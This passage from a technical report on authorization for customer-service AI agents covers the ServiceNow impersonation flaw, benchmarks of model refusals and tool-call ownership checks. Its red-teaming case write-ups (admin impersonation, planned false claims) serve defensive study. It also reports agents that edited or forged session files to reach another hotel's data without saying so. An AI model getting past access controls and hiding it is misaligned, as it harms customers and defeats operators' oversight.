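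When ServiceNow extended the system to AI agents, it added new connections with two faults. The connections used the same unchanging secret for every customer, so anyone who learned it could send messages to any company where they were active. Auto-linking also required only an email address. If someone supplied the secret and an administrator's address, ServiceNow treated everything they wrote afterwards as coming from the administrator, without requiring the company's usual login or MFA.

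Neither the secret nor the email address was evidence of who was typing. The email address was only a claimed identity, and the secret could at best identify the service that sent the message. Because all customers shared the same secret, it could not reliably do even that.

### What the AI agents added

At first, Costello found little that an attacker could do with this impersonation. The attacker could message human support staff in an administrator's name, but the reply went to a preset address the attacker didn't control.

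AI agents made the flaw far more serious. AppOmni reports that an internal workflow could start any active agent if the user had the necessary permissions, even if the company had never made that agent available in a chat channel. ServiceNow had given customers an example agent that could create records in any table, including those that list users and their roles. In a demonstration, Costello impersonated an administrator, had the agent create a new user with full administrator rights, and logged in as that user.

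The agent asked for confirmation before it created each record. Costello could not see the question, but approved the action by sending another message in the administrator's name. The safeguard failed because the system accepted approval from the same unverified person who had made the request. A confirmation step can catch a model's mistakes, but it stops an impostor only if the system has verified who is approving.

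Okta similarly says that ServiceNow checked the impersonated user's permissions but not the requester's identity. The agent could create an administrator account because the administrator being impersonated was allowed to. Stricter permissions for ordinary employees would not have prevented this, but a less powerful agent would have limited the damage.

### Severity, dates and repair

MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the public record of the vulnerability, lists a critical severity score of 9.3 out of 10, which ServiceNow itself assigned. NVD's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*, in the US government's vulnerability database, has no separate score from NIST. ServiceNow classified the weakness as "execution with unnecessary privileges", which describes the powerful example agent better than the missing proof of identity.

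AppOmni reported the flaw on October 23, 2025. In an advisory quoted in TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation*, ServiceNow said that on October 30 it updated most of the systems it hosts. It also provided updates to customers who run the software themselves. The public record followed on January 12, 2026. The repaired versions are 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 of the Now Assist AI Agents application and 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 of the Virtual Agent API. AppOmni and the official record agree on these repaired versions, but AppOmni lists 5.0.24 as the first affected version of Now Assist AI Agents, while the official record lists 5.0.26.

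Unlike the Instagram flaw, this one has no known victims. According to Red Hot Cyber, ServiceNow said it knew of no attacks on customers, and CISA's January 2026 assessment in the public record also lists no exploitation. AppOmni, which sells protection for ServiceNow's agents, considers the flaw the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found up to that time. Costello's demonstration did end with full control of a ServiceNow system.

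ServiceNow's immediate response was to replace the shared credentials and remove the example agent. A new secret shuts out anyone who knows only the old one, but an email address is still weak evidence of identity. If a company's own connection links accounts by email address alone, anyone who obtains that connection's secret can impersonate the company's users. Costello therefore considers ServiceNow's measures a fix for one case and warns that customers may have built similar connections or equally powerful agents themselves.

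AppOmni advises companies to require MFA when someone links an outside chat to a ServiceNow account, to review new agents before they go into service and to switch off unused ones. It warns that changing the account-linking setting is not enough to enforce MFA, because the script that creates the link must also run the MFA challenge and check the result. An administrator who changes only the setting may wrongly believe that MFA is enforced.

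### The missing check

Neither system established that the attacker had a right to the account. Ana is a verified user who names someone else's account during her session, so comparing that account with her own would stop her. The same check would not have worked in the Instagram and ServiceNow cases.

| Situation | What the requester had proved | What the comparison would find |
|---|---|---|
| Ana asks the agent to change Ben's address | Control of her own account | A mismatch, so the software can refuse the call |
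| An attacker asks Instagram's tool to reset an owner's password | Control of a mailbox that the attacker chose | No verified principal to compare with the owner |
| An attacker chats with ServiceNow as an administrator | Knowledge of a shared secret and an email address | A match, because the session already names the administrator |

A developer could easily miss the ServiceNow problem because the system's records look correct. In Siu and colleagues' notation, the software would take the administrator as s_user, find the pair (s_user, s_target) in R and report no violation. The administrator's name would also appear in the audit log.

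The Decoder follows the CyberSec Guru in calling the Instagram attack a textbook confused deputy. The attack fits Hardy's informal description but not Siu and colleagues' formal condition, which applies only to an authenticated user. The ServiceNow case fits the pattern less well because the agent used the administrator's authority, which the system had wrongly assigned to the attacker.

In all three situations, code outside the model should have confirmed that the requester had proved a right to the particular account before software acted on it. Unlike Ana's shop, Instagram and ServiceNow first had to obtain that proof, and it had to rest on something the real owner had set up before the conversation began. For Instagram, that could be the email address on file or, if the owner had lost access to that mailbox, another recovery method. For ServiceNow, it could be the employee's existing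 login or authenticator app. A new mailbox or a known email address could not serve as proof, because the attackers could supply either one.

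## How reliably models refuse requests about other accounts

If no code checks account 2002 against Ana's session, only the model's refusal protects Ben's address. Many developers depend on that refusal and support it with a rule in the system prompt. Researchers have measured how well models follow such rules, mostly in simulated shops and offices. The results vary widely with the model and the attacker.

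### A simulated shop with its rules in the prompt

Much of this work builds on *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark whose lookup tool could confuse two customers with the same name and postcode. It tests whether an agent can serve customers through a whole conversation and still follow company rules. Its shop has 500 invented customers and 1,000 orders, and the agent has 15 tools, seven of which change records. A second language model plays the customer from a short script the agent does not see. When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with the one correct end state for that task and checks that the agent's replies contained the facts the customer needed.

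The agent's system prompt contains the shop's policy, which includes two rules about identity. The agent must begin by authenticating the customer by finding their user ID from an email address or from a name and postcode, even if the customer has already given the ID. The agent may also help only one user per conversation and "must deny any requests for tasks related to any other user". The retail policy in the benchmark's successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), keeps both rules.

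The code behind the tools does not necessarily enforce the rules against acting on other customers' accounts. Yao and colleagues print the source code of the tool for exchanging delivered items. It checks that the order exists and has been delivered, that the new items are available, and that the payment method belongs to the order's owner. It can't check that the owner is the customer in the conversation, because it receives only the model's arguments. If Ana asked to exchange something in Ben's order, the tool would make the exchange if the model supplied valid arguments.

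A high score on τ-bench is weak evidence that a model would refuse a request about someone else's account. The simulated customers aren't trying to get around the rules. The grading program would also miss many disclosures, since reading out another customer's order doesn't change the database. And most retail tasks don't depend much on the rules. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from GPT-4o's prompt, its success rate fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%.

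### Thirty cases with a missing token

*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues at IBM, 2025) turns τ-bench into a security test called τ-break. Most customers in the retail tasks ask for things they are allowed to have, so the researchers changed 30 of these tasks to give the agent a reason to refuse. They added a rule that the agent must ask for a secret token and verify it before proceeding, and a verification tool that rejects every token. The attack therefore succeeds whenever the agent carries out a sensitive operation. The likely harm is financial in 24 of the tasks, such as an unauthorised change to an order, and the disclosure of personal or purchase information in the other six.

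The attacker consists of several language models with access to the shop's policy. One finds the rules that block the request, two others plan what the customer should claim and leave out, and another conducts the conversation. Each case ran four times, for a total of 120 runs per model under attack.

With GPT-4o as the attacker, the attack success rate in single runs was 2.5% against an agent based on GPT-4o and 31.7% against one based on Qwen2.5-70B. When the simulated customer made the same requests without a plan, the rates were 0% and 18.3%. All the models tested date from 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to current products. They also reflect the pairing of attacker and agent more than the agent alone. With Qwen2.5-70B as the attacker, the success rate against GPT-4o was 9.2%, nearly four times as high as with GPT-4o as the attacker.

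These cases are closer to the Instagram takeovers than to Ana's request, because the agent fails to ask for proof of identity rather than ignoring a mismatch between two accounts. A model could be good at avoiding one mistake and poor at avoiding the other.

τ-break also has 20 airline cases, and the 70% attack success rate against GPT-4o that Nakash and colleagues emphasise comes from those. The airline's rules concern matters such as which tickets a passenger may cancel and which benefits come with a membership. A typical attack is a false claim to have bought insurance. The figure therefore can't be read as a rate of access to other people's accounts.

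### From one attempt to a hundred

A rate of 2.5% sounds low, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

For p = 0.025 and n = 100, all the attempts fail with probability 0.975^100, or about 8%, so the attacker has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

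The assumption of independence is doubtful, and it can be tested with the τ-break results. Nakash and colleagues report both the single-run rates and the share of cases in which at least one of the four runs succeeded. The values in the last column below are calculated from the single-run rates using the formula with n = 4.

| Agent's model | Successful attacks in 120 runs | Single-run rate | At least one success in four runs | Same, if runs were independent |
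|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 | 2.5% | 6.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19 | 15.8% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20 | 16.7% | 33.3% | 51.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22 | 18.3% | 30.0% | 55.5% |
| Qwen2.5-70B | 38 | 31.7% | 46.7% | 78.2% |

For every model, the observed rate over four tries is lower than it would be if runs were independent, because failures cluster in certain cases. This is clearest for Qwen2.5-70B. Its published rates for one, two, three and four tries together imply that it failed all four runs in seven cases, two runs in three cases, one run in four cases and none in the remaining 16. If runs were independent, we would expect fewer than seven cases with no failures and probably none with four. GPT-4o's three failures fell in two cases, which is too few to establish a pattern on their own.

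So the 92% figure overstates the risk from someone who keeps repeating one request, because if the model reliably refuses that request, repeating it won't help. The figure is more realistic for someone who tries a different kind of request after each refusal, or for a hundred customers who each try their own request.

The clustering may also be partly due to the experiment's design. The attacker made one plan for each case, used it in all four runs, and did not learn from earlier refusals. A real attacker who changed plans might get through in some of the 16 cases that looked safe. Four clean runs are also weak evidence, since zero failures in four trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 49% by the formula that Baig and colleagues used for their hotel tests.

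### What policy reminders achieved

The easiest response to such results is to improve the prompt, and Nakash and colleagues tried three ways of doing so. One ranks the policy above all other instructions and puts the customer's messages last. Another repeats the whole policy before the agent's responses. In the third, a separate model selects the passages relevant to the customer's request, and only those are repeated. The rates without a defence match the airline results, so the test evidently covered the airline's rules, not the shop's token check.

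| Prompt | GPT-4o, single run | GPT-4o, four tries | Qwen2.5-70B, single run | Qwen2.5-70B, four tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.0% | 85.0% | 80.0% | 100% |
| Policy ranked first | 57.5% | 80.0% | 68.8% | 90.0% |
| Whole policy repeated | 52.5% | 75.0% | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Relevant passages repeated | 36.2% | 55.0% | 71.2% | 90.0% |

Repeating the relevant passages takes little work and roughly halved GPT-4o's single-run failure rate. It helped Qwen2.5-70B much less, and DeepSeek-V3 failed slightly more often with each of the three prompts than without them. Even in the best result, an attacker with four tries succeeded against GPT-4o in more than half of the cases.

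A likely reason is that a reminder helps only when the model has lost track of the rule. In many of these attacks, the attacker supplies a false fact that would make the request permissible under the rule, then repeats it after a refusal. For example, a passenger may falsely claim to have insurance so that the request appears to satisfy the insurance rule. Similarly, a reminder to serve only the logged-in customer does not help if the model mistakenly treats Ben as that customer.

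A prompt rule did better in the hotel tests by Baig and colleagues, although those agents faced a plausible business reason rather than a planned attack. It is harder to show that a prompt is good enough for a large service. To keep the chance of any attempt succeeding below 1% over 10,000 independent attempts, the success rate per attempt must be at most about one in a million. By the same formula as before, a developer would need roughly 3.8 million trials without a failure to show this, and would have to start again after changing the model or the prompt.

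### Keeping a secret from some users

The broadest evidence on more recent models comes from Muses-Bench. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used it to test 26 models. In the access control test, the agent guards a restricted resource such as a salary database. The agent's prompt contains the protected information and a list of the people allowed to have it. Several simulated users then talk to the agent for up to ten rounds. The agent should give the full content to anyone on the list and refuse everyone else.

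There are 216 scenarios. In some, the unauthorised users simply ask. In others, they claim an authorization they don't have, press the agent to hurry or play a role. Yang and colleagues also varied how the prompt marks each speaker, which made little difference compared with the choice of model. They report two scores:

Privacy = 1 − (unauthorised users to whom the agent leaked or granted access) / (all unauthorised users)

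Utility = (authorised users who received the content) / (all authorised users)

An agent that refused everybody would score 100% for privacy and zero for utility, so neither number means much alone.

| Model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 99.9% | 60.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1% | 92.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1% | 84.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3% | 97.5% |

GPT-5.6-Sol leaked almost nothing, but it failed to serve about four in ten of the users entitled to an answer. In a shop, that would mean refusing to tell Ana about her own orders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 erred toward disclosing too much. GLM-5.3, an open-weights model, leaked less than Claude Sonnet 5 and served more of the entitled users, so a model can reduce leaks without refusing more legitimate requests.

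Averaging over users can make leaks look rarer than they are. In a closer analysis of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a privacy score of 77.8% by the last round, yet 36.3% of its conversations contained a leak to at least one unauthorised person. The share of conversations with a leak is more useful to a company that has to report each breach.

Privacy scores also tend to fall over a conversation, most steeply in the first six rounds. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 99.7% in the first round to 91.1% in the tenth, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 98.6% to 77.8%. GPT-5.2 stayed at 100%. The three models look almost equally safe after one round, so a developer who tests only the first reply would not learn which ones can withstand a persistent customer.

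Ana is alone with the shop's agent, whereas most of these conversations have several speakers. Yang and colleagues also reran the scenarios for four models with the other speakers removed. GPT-5.2 had leaked nothing when other speakers were present, but it leaked in 32% of the conversations when it was alone with the attacker. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better alone, and its privacy score rose from 78.3% to 89.6%. A model that does well in a group chat may therefore do badly in a private one, even against the same attack.

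### Verified identities and an external gate

An appendix to Muses-Bench tests two measures that might help, but on a different task, in which users of different rank give conflicting instructions and the model must carry out the right ones.

The milder aid adds to the prompt a list of authenticated identities, roles and ranks, and a procedure for resolving conflicts. Accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points for Qwen3-30B and fell by 5.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes for GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini were within the margin of error. Giving a model correct information about who is speaking is evidently not enough if the model still has to apply it.

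The other aid is a gate outside the model that removes lower-ranking users' requests before the model receives them. It raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 49.5% to 64.8%. Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell by 5.2 points, again within the margin of error. Yang and colleagues suggest that such filtering can remove context a model needs. They call the gate an oracle because it keeps exactly the users with the highest authority, and they present it as a diagnostic tool rather than a product.

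These mixed results aren't evidence against checking tool calls, because the gate controls what the model reads, while per-call authorization controls what software does with the model's output. Yang and colleagues also didn't test the gate on the access-control scenarios.

The access-control scenarios in Muses-Bench test disclosure, not tool calls that change accounts. The secret is already in the model's context, and the model only has to keep it out of the reply. In Ana's shop, Ben's record enters the context only if the model requests it and the software returns it. The model therefore has one more opportunity to refuse, and the developer can check the request before the software returns the record, a step with no equivalent in Muses-Bench. But a wrong tool call can change Ben's address even if the agent's reply reveals nothing.

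### Hostile requests for other customers' orders

The test closest to Ana's case evaluated a safeguard called Agent-C. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added 17 hostile retail cases and 17 hostile airline cases to τ-bench. In each, the simulated customer wants something the policy forbids, such as the details of someone else's order. The policy is in the agent's prompt, as usual.

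Without a safeguard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the harmful task in 29.4% of the retail runs and 11.8% of the airline runs. GPT-5 did so in 3.9% and 2.0%, respectively. These rates count only runs in which the agent made the whole series of forbidden calls. Lesser violations were much more common. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept to the full policy in only 23.5% of the hostile retail runs. The violations that Kamath and colleagues saw in these two models included calls that fetched another user's details or reservation.

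However, these rates combine several goals. One of the retail policies forbids refunds to any payment method other than the original one or an existing gift card, and a customer can break that rule with their own order. Kamath and colleagues don't give a separate rate for requests about other customers. With 17 cases, a single case also changes the result by almost six percentage points.

Agent-C is software that checks each proposed tool call against formal rules before it runs. With it, neither model completed a harmful task in any run, and both finished slightly more of the ordinary tasks than without it. The rule for reading an order requires that an earlier lookup by email returned the order's owner. This checks ownership but relies on the shop's weak authentication. As printed, the rule would also accept a second lookup later in the conversation, so a customer could satisfy it for Ben's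 order by giving Ben's email address, unless a separate rule prevented the switch.

Newer models seem to follow rules better when nobody is attacking them. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times each on 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. They left out the other 24 because an earlier study had found errors in them. (Nakash and colleagues drew their 20 airline cases from the same 50, which is another reason for caution about the 70% figure.) A language model judged whether each agent had followed rules such as verifying the customer's identity and blocking unauthorised changes. The most recent models broke these rules much less often.

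Rabanser and colleagues also found that agents often succeeded at a task in one run and failed at it in another, even with settings meant to make their output most repeatable. Consistency had improved little over two years. A developer who sees a new model refuse Ana's request once therefore can't assume it will refuse the same request the next day.

No published test appears to isolate the case of a verified customer who asks only for another customer's account. Baig and colleagues tested a verified user, but that user had rights to both hotels involved. The customers in τ-break can't prove their claims, and Muses-Bench has no tools. Developers can run the missing test on their own agent by logging in as one test customer and requesting another's records over many rounds and in many forms. Failures should be counted from the log of tool calls rather than from the replies, because an agent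 may fetch the other customer's record and then decline to discuss it.

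## Checking every tool call against the session's verified user

The shop can block Ana's request in the software that runs tool calls, without relying on the model to refuse her. The software can look up who owns each account, order or file in a call, compare the owner with the customer who logged in, and refuse the call if they differ. The comparison takes only a few lines of code, but applying it to every tool and to everything a call can refer to is harder.

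### Taking the account number away from the model

The safest argument is one the model can't set. Ana's session already contains her account number, so the tool for changing addresses doesn't need to ask for one:

```
offered to the model:    change_address(new_street)

when the model calls it:
    account = session.account        # from the login, not the chat
    update_address(account, new_street)
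```

This technique is called argument binding, and it means the application fills in an argument from a source the conversation cannot influence. *Using AI Agents parameters outside of the model's scope*, a blog post about the database RavenDB, shows it in a working product. The developer attaches a customer ID to each conversation and marks it as hidden from the model. When the model requests the customer's recent orders, the database itself adds the ID to the query.

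In their hotel experiment, Baig and colleagues tested the effect of removing the hotel number from the tool's arguments. The original tool had served every request for a second hotel. They ran 56 trials with the changed tool, giving agents the same business reason to look at the second hotel. At least 24 of the agents tried to get the data, and one searched the tool's help text for a hotel parameter, but the tool never accepted a call that named the other hotel.

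Twelve agents obtained the data anyway. They used their command-line access to change which hotel the server associated with their session. Seven edited the session file they had been given, and five wrote a new one. None mentioned this in their answers. Eleven of the 12 ran on Gemini and one on GPT, while Claude did not do it in any of its 13 trials. The experiment kept the session in an ordinary text file that agents could edit, whereas the researchers' production system uses signed login data. Argument binding therefore works only if the agent can't write to the source of the bound value.

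In Ana's shop, the model can no longer pass on her request about account 2002. It may tell her so, or it may call the tool with the street she gave, which would change Ana's own address. The tool's result should name the account it changed so that the model can report the change correctly. If the model adds an "account" argument that the tool does not have, the dispatcher should reject the call rather than ignore the argument, because the rejection leaves a record of the attempt. Ben's address stays the same in all of these cases.

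### Looking up who owns an order

An order number has to come from the conversation, so the shop can't bind it the same way. The chatbot described in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) passes the number from a customer's message to a function that looks up the order without checking who owns it.

Suppose Ana requests a refund on order 7315, which Ben placed. Before the refund function runs, the dispatcher calls this one:

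```
function authorize(session, call):
    try:
        user = session.verified_principal
        rule = rules[call.tool]
        for each argument in call:
            kind = rule.kind_of(argument)
            if kind is "free value" or "public item":
                continue
            owner = owner_of(kind, argument.value)
            if owner != user and not has_grant(owner, user, call.tool, argument.value):
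                return DENY
        return ALLOW
    on any error:
        return DENY
```

The developer writes a rule for each tool that specifies the kind of each argument. A new street is a free value and a product number refers to a public item, but orders, tickets, files and stored payment cards all have owners. If Ana is the verified user and the agent tries to refund order 7315, the checking function finds that the order belongs to Ben and that he has not granted Ana access. It returns DENY, and the refund function never runs. A missing login, a tool without a rule, an argument of unknown kind or a nonexistent order causes an error, and the call is also refused.

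The loop has to cover every argument that refers to something with an owner. Otherwise Ana could exchange an item in her own order and charge the difference to Ben's stored card. The grant lookup includes the tool, so a grant that lets Ana see Ben's orders does not also let her refund them.

Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) proposes a similar check for the Instagram takeovers. Its example function takes the principal from the authenticated session and raises an error unless that principal owns the account. The check adds two lines of code. It would have stopped the attackers, but it would also have blocked owners who were locked out of their accounts, because they have no session. It works as written for Ana, who is logged in.

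A refusal doesn't have to end the conversation. In one of Kamath and colleagues' test cases, a small model tried to fetch an order before identifying the customer. Agent-C rejected the call, and the model then identified the customer and completed the task. If the shop's software replies that it found no such order on this account, the model can ask Ana whether she mistyped the number. The software should give the same reply for Ben's order as for a nonexistent number, so that Ana can't find out which order numbers are real.

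Some calls, such as a refund that waits overnight in a queue, take effect later. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) warn that delayed operations may outlive the approvals under which an agent prepared them. The software must therefore look up Ana's grant again before it pays out the refund, in case Ben withdrew the grant that evening.

These checks rely on the shop's own records. *BACGUARD* (2026), which describes a guard for web applications, notes that software can detect this kind of access only if it has accurate ownership data. An order placed without an account has no owner to look up, so the function would refuse even the person who placed it.

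### Making the database return only the user's rows

The function above checks the records a call names, but a search can return records that nobody named. The shop can cover searches by adding the owner to the query itself:

```
SELECT * FROM orders
WHERE order_id = 7315
  AND owner_id = current_session_user()
```

For Ana, this query returns nothing. Without the order number, it would return only her own orders, so Ben's never enter the model's context.

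If developers have to add the ownership condition by hand, they will eventually forget it. Baig and colleagues point out that with n tools using m tables, there are up to n × m places to forget it, and that forgetting it produces no error. Some databases, including PostgreSQL and SQL Server, can add the condition to every query automatically through row-level security. MySQL lacks this feature, so the researchers built restricted views of the tables and gave the application no access to the tables themselves, which made any query that bypassed the views fail. Their production system used a weaker arrangement, in which a software module adds the condition to each query. Any code that connects to the database without that module can read every hotel's data.

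The views were both safer and faster than the module. For a user with rights to 20 hotels, the median query took about 1.5 seconds through the views and 10.1 seconds through the module, mainly because the database lacked a suitable index.

A query often combines several tables, and an ownership condition on one does not restrict the others. In the hotel database, a booking at one hotel could point to a guest record created by another. In the worst pair of tables, 15.72% of rows crossed between hotels, and every crossing record that the researchers inspected contained a name and a telephone number. Their software therefore adds the condition to each table in a query. For users with no rights to any hotel, it adds a condition that is always false, because a query with no condition would return everything.

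Applications often reuse open database connections to save time, which creates another risk. If a connection still carries Ana's identity when Ben's request uses it, Ben receives Ana's rows even though every query is correct. Baig and colleagues avoided this by opening a new connection for each request. They later measured the delay at 638 milliseconds, partly because of their network. They now think resetting the identity before each reuse would be better, but they haven't tried it.

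Document searches need the same check. *Securing the Agent* (2026) proposes labelling each document with its owner when it enters the index, checking permissions before the search and filtering the passages afterwards. Some search systems can filter by owner only after ranking the results. Ana still can't see Ben's documents in that case, but they may push some of her own out of the ranking.

A shop should use both the database condition and the check on the call. The database condition protects tools whose developer forgot what a search could return, but it works only if Ana's identity reaches the database. The check on the call can distinguish a refund from a change of address, which the database condition may not do because both update the same order.

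### What common agent kits leave to the developer

Mellafe Zuvic's audit found that developers using LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex or the Stripe Agent Toolkit to build an agent have to add this check themselves. Each kit offers only partial controls.

LangChain lets developers attach functions that run when the agent calls a tool, but a value returned by such a function does not block the call. Developers can also have a person approve calls. When the model names an unknown tool, LlamaIndex returns a "tool not found" message to the model and doesn't record a security event. Stripe's kit, which lets agents use the payment company's services, has a list of permitted actions and works with keys that limit access. Within those limits, it forwards the model's choice of customer, amount and payment. Mellafe Zuvic did not examine Stripe's remote servers, which may make further checks.

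To show that the gap matters, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a prewritten tool call to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain ran the call against a simulated payment service, and the payout account changed. Because the call was prewritten, the demonstration is evidence about LangChain and not about any model.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, has the same gap. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* notes that the protocol has no built-in step that checks a call against a policy before it runs. Microsoft offers an open-source toolkit that adds one.

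### ScopeGate's five stages

Mellafe Zuvic also built a check called ScopeGate, which sits between the model and the tools. It contains no language model and runs five stages in order.

| Stage | Condition for the call to continue | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The policy lists the tool | Refunds are on the list, deleting products is not |
| Authorization | Each restricted argument has a permitted value | The refund goes to an approved account |
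| Money ceiling | The amount is a finite number from zero up to a limit | A refund of at most $200 |
| Idempotency | A call that needs one comes with a trusted key that identifies the operation | The same refund cannot go out twice |
| Default deny | The call has passed every earlier stage without an error | Anything else leads to a refusal |

The authorization stage adds a check that the kits lack. When Mellafe Zuvic sent the prepared payout call through ScopeGate, ScopeGate blocked it because the attacker's account was not in the permitted set.

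ScopeGate's published authorization stage checks an argument only if the policy lists permitted values for it. If the shop lists permitted payout accounts but no order numbers, ScopeGate accepts any order number. The function for Ana's shop is stricter because it refuses any call that contains an argument of an unknown kind.

### What the zeros mean

ScopeGate made no errors in three tests. In one, Mellafe Zuvic tried 48 prepared attacks, including account names with invisible characters or lookalike letters, misspelled tool names and strange amounts. In another, a language model made 40 attempts to get past ScopeGate and received the reason for each refusal. Twenty-nine of its attempts were unauthorized calls, nine were malformed and two were legitimate. In the third, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls.

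If these had been random samples, they would leave room for quite high error rates. The highest rate p that is still compatible with no errors in n trials, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

| Test | Errors | Highest compatible rate if the trials were random |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared attacks | 0 of 48 | 6.1% |
| Unauthorized calls by the attacking model | 0 of 29 | 9.8% |
| Legitimate calls | 0 of 10 | 25.9% |

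(The formula used earlier for the hotel tests gives slightly higher limits, such as 7.4% for 48 trials, because it belongs to a two-sided interval.)

However, a person chose the 48 attacks rather than drawing them at random, so 6% is not an estimate of how often ScopeGate fails. Many of the attacks also test the same line of code. For example, one exact comparison with a list rejects both an account name with an added space and one with a lookalike letter. ScopeGate also always gives the same answer to the same call under the same policy. The important question is therefore whether any input gets through, because an attacker who finds one can use it every time.

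The 48 attacks found such an input in an earlier version. Computers use the value NaN, "not a number", for undefined results, and any test of whether NaN is greater than another number is false. The earlier version refused a payment if its amount was greater than the limit, so a payment of NaN passed. The current version requires a finite amount within the limits. Random testing with ordinary amounts would probably never have found this bug. Chosen attacks are good at finding mistakes, but their success can't be used to calculate how often the system fails.

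Baig and colleagues found a similar mistake in code that reads a user's permitted hotels from login data. Python's standard digit pattern also accepts digits from other scripts, such as Arabic-Indic, which Python then converts to ordinary numbers. Two permission names that look different to an administrator could therefore grant access to the same hotel. The repaired code accepts only the digits 0 to 9 and rejects leading zeros. In general, a check should convert a value once and pass the result to the tool, so that both act on the same account.

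The evidence about legitimate calls is the weakest of the three. A shop that wrongly refuses even 2% of its customers' requests will soon get complaints, and ten calls are far too few to detect that rate.

Mellafe Zuvic also reports how often 27 models attempted unauthorized calls when nothing blocked them. Twelve cheaper models did so in 60.3% of trials on average, and 15 flagship models in 18.9%. Unlike Ana's request, the forbidden instruction in these trials was in text that the agent read while working for an honest user, and its wording made the forbidden action look necessary for the user's task. A model may ignore instructions in a document but obey a customer, or the reverse. Models often attempted unauthorized calls, which is a reason to check them, but these figures don't measure how often a dishonest customer would succeed.

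### From a fixed list to a list for each session

ScopeGate's tests used a single merchant, so the policy could name the one account that should receive payouts. A shop with thousands of customers can't use a fixed list. If the list contains every customer's account, it contains 2002 and approves Ana's request. If it contains only 1001, it refuses Ben when he asks about his own account. The list has to depend on the session:

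A(s) = { x : u owns x, or the owner of x has granted u access to it },

where s is the session, u is its verified principal, and x is an account, order or other record.

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) compares several kinds of check, with and without the user's identity, on nine incidents from a study of agents in a live environment. A check that looked only at tools and arguments blocked four incidents, while one that also verified who sent each message blocked all nine. In the five incidents that only the identity check blocked, an impostor requested something the owner was entitled to do, so a rule that ignored identity would have had to allow both people or refuse both. Kodathala wrote simplified versions of the competing designs, so the results are better evidence about the ideas than about particular products.

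Mellafe Zuvic requires that policy data come from sources that no model can influence and that it stay fixed throughout a conversation. If a shop applied this literally, its list of the orders Ana may act on would be made at login and could go out of date during the chat. If Ana placed a new order and then tried to cancel it, the list would not include it. If Ben withdrew a grant, the list would still include the order it covered. The shop can instead fix only Ana's identity for the session and look up ownership at each tool call.

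This is safe as long as no agent can change the ownership records or grants. Suppose the shop adds a tool for sharing orders with a family member. Planted text in Ben's conversation could then make his agent grant Ana access, and the check would approve her requests. Creating a grant should therefore require a step outside the chat, such as Ben confirming it on his account page.

Ownership is also the wrong test for some tool-call arguments, such as the payee. In a simulated bank, Kodathala restricted payments to known payees. With both models tested, agents went from completing 100% of ordinary tasks to 80%, because the check blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee. A session list wouldn't solve this, since the customer doesn't own the payee. An ownership check can limit whose money the agent moves, but the destination needs a separate rule or a confirmation.

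### A test with two accounts

Missing ownership checks are common even in software without agents. *Broken Object Level Authorization in the Wild* (2026) drew on 200 access-control reports published on HackerOne, a platform where companies pay for reports of security flaws, and 66 of them were rated high or critical in severity. The sample favoured popular reports, so it can't show how common the flaw is, but it gives developers good reason to test for it.

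The shop can create two test customers, Ana and Ben, each with orders, tickets, files and payment cards. The tester logs in as Ana and tries every tool with identifiers that belong to Ben:

| Call while logged in as Ana | Correct result |
|---|---|
| A refund on Ana's order | Success |
| A refund on Ben's order | Refusal, with Ben's records unchanged |
| An exchange in Ana's order, charged to Ben's card | Refusal |
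| A look at Ben's order after Ben has granted read access | Success |
| A refund on Ben's order with the same grant | Refusal |
| A look at Ben's order after Ben has withdrawn the grant | Refusal |
| A look at an order that does not exist | The same reply as for Ben's order without a grant |
| A search without a customer's name | Only Ana's records |

The tester then logs in as Ben and repeats everything in the other direction. The direction can change the result if a tool returns the first match. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, the original lookup caused no mistaken changes when the shop stored the other customer after the right one, so a tester who tried only that order would have found nothing wrong.

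These calls should go straight to the dispatcher, without a model. The test then needs so little compute that it can run after every change to the software. Bypassing the model also prevents a misleading pass. If the tester only chats with the agent and the model declines, no call reaches the check, so the agent would pass even if the check did not exist. Conversations are still useful as an additional test. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) counts the calls a model attempts separately from those the software runs. The attempts measure the model's behaviour, so a flaw in the check shows only in the calls that run.

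The successes in the table matter as much as the refusals, because a broken server that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Baig and colleagues included calls that should succeed as controls in their tests. They also found that one of their older tests always recorded the same verdict, so it could not fail.

Their logs were also misleading, because some agents used the session file of a neighbouring trial and the server recorded those actions under the other trial's name. A tester should therefore compare Ben's records before and after each call, and search the tool results and replies for values that occur only in Ben's data. Zhao and colleagues recommend counting mistaken changes, leaks and completed tasks together, since a tool can do well on one of these and badly on another.

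### Labels and model judges

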